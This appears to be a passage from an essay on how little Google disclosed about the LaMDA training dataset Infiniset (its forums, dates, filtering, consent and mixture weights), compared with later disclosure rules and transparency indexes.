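A direct test could have used small models instead of a second LaMDA. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open collection of three trillion tokens, including 89 billion from Reddit, and test their decisions about the data on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They change one thing about the data, keep the model and the training the same, stop after at most 150 billion tokens and compare the results on eight benchmarks. They found, for example, that filtering web pages for quality improved the model. Google's 2-billion-parameter LaMDA was trained on about as much text as these test runs, and a few such runs with 30%, 50% and 70% dialogue would have taken very little compute compared with training the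 largest model. Small models do not always predict what large ones will do, but the runs would have given a first answer to the question Appendix E leaves open.

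## What Google left out, and what developers disclose now

Outside researchers could test different shares of dialogue themselves if they had Infiniset, or a description good enough to rebuild something like it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard for such descriptions well before LaMDA. Every dataset would come with answers to a common set of questions, like the datasheet for an electronic component. The questions cover what the data contains, how and when its creators collected and cleaned it, and whether the people in it agreed. One aim is to let researchers reconstruct a dataset that they cannot access. Timnit Gebru was working at Google by the time of the paper's January 2020 version, two years before the LaMDA paper.

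The LaMDA paper answers few of these questions, which is not unusual. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of public datasets and found that the sections on collection and processing were the least complete. But people can at least inspect a public dataset themselves, whereas nobody outside Google can fill the gaps in Infiniset's description by looking at the data.

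### Which forums

The LaMDA paper says only that the dialogue came from "public forums". In *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*, the AI researcher Owain Evans reasonably took this to mean that Google had not used private conversations from services such as Gmail.

Reddit is the only forum for which there is real evidence. In April 2023, it announced that it would charge large users for its API, which programs use to download posts in bulk. Business Insider cited a New York Times report that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had used the API to train their language models, and said Google had not immediately responded to a request for comment. *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* (Gordon, 2023) goes further, stating that Google and OpenAI had "previously said" they used Reddit data to train the models behind Bard and ChatGPT. Bard ran on LaMDA at the time.

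Gordon doesn't say when or where Google made that statement, and the article doesn't mention Infiniset. "Reddit data" is also ambiguous, because it could mean users' conversations or the web pages they linked to. OpenAI's WebText consists of the linked pages, and Search Engine Journal notes that Google built a similar dataset in 2020. Only the conversations would belong in the dialogue half of Infiniset.

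Another hint comes from PaLM, the larger language model Google announced in April 2022. Google based PaLM's training data on LaMDA's and described half of PaLM's data as social media conversations. If these are largely the same conversations used for LaMDA, the "public forums" in the LaMDA paper include sites that Google elsewhere calls social media, and Reddit fits both descriptions. But GLaM's data table lists conversations and forums separately, so Google's researchers did not always treat the two labels as equivalent.

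Infiniset therefore probably contains Reddit conversations, but their share is unknown. Fortune (2024) cited reports that Google was paying $60 million a year for access to Reddit's API. That shows what the posts were worth to Google by then, but not what it had used for LaMDA.

The longer lists of forums are guesses. Search Engine Journal's includes Facebook, Quora and YouTube, all taken from MassiveWeb, a dataset that DeepMind built for a different model, and the article says it isn't suggesting LaMDA was trained on those sites. *Google Bard*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai, has a table that lists 1,405 billion tokens beside the note "assume Reddit, Twitter". That figure is 50% of Infiniset's stored tokens. The calculation treats what is probably a mixture weight as a share of the stored text.

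Without the names of the forums, readers can't tell whose habits of speech the model learned. They also can't check whether those forums contained answers to the tests researchers later gave LaMDA, since Google's own search for overlaps left out the conversations.

### Dates and amounts

The only known collection date for any part of Infiniset is April 2019, for C4. Infiniset must have been complete by August 2021, when Google's paper on program synthesis reported the same totals. The oldest forum posts could date from 2019 or from the 1990s. Willison, a programmer who reviewed Bard in March 2023, did not believe Google had shared a cut-off date for its training data, although OpenAI had given September 2021 as the cut-off for its models.

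LaMDA's conversations are little help in working out when Infiniset's data ends. In one, the model, speaking as Mount Everest, mentions that the climbing season closed in March 2020. But the fine-tuned model could look things up on the web and gave a link with that answer, so the fact may not have come from Infiniset. Without an end date, nobody can tell whether a benchmark was published early enough to have leaked into the training text.

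The paper also gives no token count for any single source, so readers cannot tell whether Google had a huge amount of conversation data or repeated a modest amount during training.

### Filtering and duplicates

Gebru and colleagues ask creators to describe any errors or redundancies in the data and anything they removed. Google did this for Meena by listing seven filters. For Infiniset, Thoppilan and colleagues describe how they split the text into tokens but not how they cleaned it. They mention filtering pretraining data as one known way to reduce bias but don't say whether they did so.

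Other researchers could examine C4 in 2021 because Google had released a version of the dataset. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of their study, a banned-word filter had removed 42% of the pages associated with African American English and 32% of those associated with Hispanic English. Nobody outside Google can check whether it used a similar filter on Infiniset. Such a filter could have distorted Infiniset's dialogue more, because forum posts contain more slang and swearing than most web pages.

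The same study found that English Wikipedia's desktop and mobile sites are the second and third largest sources in C4. Infiniset includes Wikipedia separately as well as C4, so it probably contains duplicates. Unless Google removed the overlap, the model trained on some articles from both sources, in addition to the repeated passes that Wikipedia's mixture weight implies.

### Personal data, permission and languages

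People write about their health, families and politics on forums, often under names that others can trace. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times that the site contains many things people would "only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all". Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that language models can reveal personal information from their training text, and cite research in which such text was extracted from a model. They do not say whether they removed names, email addresses or phone numbers from Infiniset.

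"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" also does not discuss consent. Gebru and colleagues ask whether creators told people about the collection, whether those people agreed and whether they could later withdraw. Anyone could read a "public" forum, but that doesn't mean its members agreed to have their messages used as training data. Google has not named the forums, so someone who posted on one cannot find out whether their messages were included, let alone ask Google to remove them.

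The paper lists no licences either. Wikipedia's articles carry an open licence, but C4's largest sources include the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and the Guardian, which own the copyright in much of what they publish. Readers also cannot check whether Google had an agreement with the forums' owners, downloaded posts through a free interface or crawled the pages.

The paper's only figures on language are that "over 90%" of the training data was English and the weight given to non-English web pages. French and German were probably among the other languages, because in one sample conversation LaMDA tells a short story in both without using its translation tool. Its German was imperfect, and the beaver in the French version becomes a "Stoffratte", roughly a "cloth rat". All the fine-tuning and evaluation data was in English, so the paper's scores don't show how well or how safely the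 model worked in any other language.

### What Google published about its other models

Google could have described Infiniset in more detail without releasing any text, as it had just done for GLaM. In December 2021, a month before the LaMDA paper, Du and colleagues published the number of stored tokens and the mixture weight for each of GLaM's six sources. The two papers share at least ten authors. The last column below divides each weight by the source's share of all stored tokens. A value of 1 means Google sampled the source in proportion to its size.

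| GLaM source | Stored tokens | Mixture weight | Weight ÷ share of stored tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 143 billion | 42% | 4.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 6% | 32 |
| Conversations | 174 billion | 28% | 2.6 |
| Forums | 247 billion | 2% | 0.13 |
| Books | 390 billion | 20% | 0.82 |
| News | 650 billion | 2% | 0.05 |

The table shows which sources the GLaM team favored. A token of Wikipedia was 650 times as likely to appear in training as a token of news, and the team sampled conversations at about 20 times the rate of forum pages. If the LaMDA paper had included one more column of numbers, readers could make the same comparison for Infiniset, and no one would argue about what its percentages mean. GLaM's table still leaves out a lot, including the names of the forums and news sites.

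Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens from social media conversations, filtered web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and GitHub code. If half of those tokens were conversation, Google had about 390 billion tokens of it soon after LaMDA, unless many were repeats. This fits the larger estimates of Infiniset's dialogue, although PaLM used a different tokenizer and Google may have added new conversations.

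In May 2023, Google replaced LaMDA in Bard with PaLM 2, a better model, but disclosed less about its training data than it had about LaMDA's. Google named the kinds of data but not their proportions, and the often-quoted figure of 3.6 trillion tokens comes from press reports.

### What a reader can learn about Gemini

Google has changed its disclosures since then, but it has not resumed describing the mixture. The introduction to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more information about the training dataset than earlier cards gave. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for the next model in the family, refers readers back to that card.

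The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, scores developers on more specific questions, giving them a point for each item of information they disclose about their main model. In the December 2025 edition, CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave the company 5 points out of 20 on the questions about data. Google earned points for explaining how websites can opt out of its crawling, for example, but none for the size, languages or composition of its data.

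Google's 2022 description of Infiniset would probably have earned the point for composition. The index requires the shares of the main kinds of data to one significant figure, and its model answer, which puts social media at 40% and news at 20%, is a list like the one in Appendix E. The description would have failed on languages, because the index requires every language that makes up at least 1% of the text. The point for size would also be doubtful, because the index counts only the data used in training, and 2.81 trillion tokens is the amount Google stored. A developer that answered in full would therefore disclose a breakdown like Infiniset's, but participation in the index is voluntary.

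The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated in July, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. It does not cover the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, whose release Kavukcuoglu announced in November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

The EU's form has three ranges for the amount of text, and Infiniset would fall in the middle one, which spans a factor of 10,000, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Developers are also asked to list large public datasets and the most relevant websites they crawled, but not each source's share of the training. If Google had filled in the form completely for LaMDA, readers might have learned the names of the forums but not that they supplied half of the mixture.

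For Gemini 3 Pro, Google neither named its data sources nor gave their shares of the training data. In the parts of the form for public datasets and domain names, the company refers to "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It does not mention forums, so readers cannot tell how much of the training text, if any, came from them. A Korean post on the PyTorchKR forum, *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), criticizes Google for naming no datasets but notes that the company ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Google's summary for Gemma 4, a separate family of models, uses much of the same wording.

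On some points, the EU summary is still better than the LaMDA paper. It gives January 2025 as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off, lists deduplication and filtering for safety and quality, and says that Google trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. Google had declined to list its sources of user data for Stanford's voluntary index, so the legal requirement produced new information.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Like the EU form, it does not require the share of each source, so a developer could comply without revealing a mixture like Infiniset's.

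Dolma, the open text collection, is the clearest contrast with all of these. Its creators named Reddit as a source, counted the tokens from it, and released both the text and the software they used to process it. If a model was trained on Dolma, anyone can search the text to check whether it included the answer to a test question.

### The arguments over disclosure

Google told Stanford that it withholds details for security reasons, because disclosing them would make "data poisoning" (planting text on the web so that models trained on it misbehave) easier and help attackers extract private information from models. The poisoning concern is partly valid. Estimates for LaMDA suggest that training repeated the programming pages several times but never used most of the collection, so an attacker who knew how heavily each source was weighted would plant a false tutorial rather than an ordinary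 web page. But nobody can poison a dataset that a company has already collected. The remaining risk is to later models that draw on the same sites, and Reddit and Wikipedia are obvious targets anyway. Google's chatbot stopped using LaMDA in 2023, so security is a weak reason to keep secret which forums were in the model's training data.

Privacy is a good reason not to release the posts themselves, because a dataset's creators can't withdraw a post once other people have copied it. It is a much weaker reason not to name the forums, because the people who wrote the posts have the most to lose and need the names to object.

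Competition and legal risk are probably also motives, though Google did not mention either to Stanford. Finding a good mixture takes expensive experiments, and rivals could copy a published one for free. But this concern is strongest for new models, and Google published the proportions for GLaM, LaMDA and PaLM when they were new. The legal risk is that naming a site gives its owner grounds to demand payment or sue. The EU law intends this, since its preamble, according to the PyTorchKR post, says the summaries should help copyright holders exercise and enforce their rights. A company that discloses alone takes on a risk that its silent competitors avoid, which is a reason to require specific answers from every company rather than rely on voluntary disclosure.

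The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders find problems that developers miss or do not report, as outside researchers did with C4's word filter. But those researchers needed the text itself. Even a complete list of Infiniset's forums and their sizes would not show which messages a filter had removed. Google could let independent auditors examine the data without publishing it, which would avoid most of the security and privacy risks. Stanford's index includes a question about whether any outside organization has such access, which Google declined to answer, again for security reasons.
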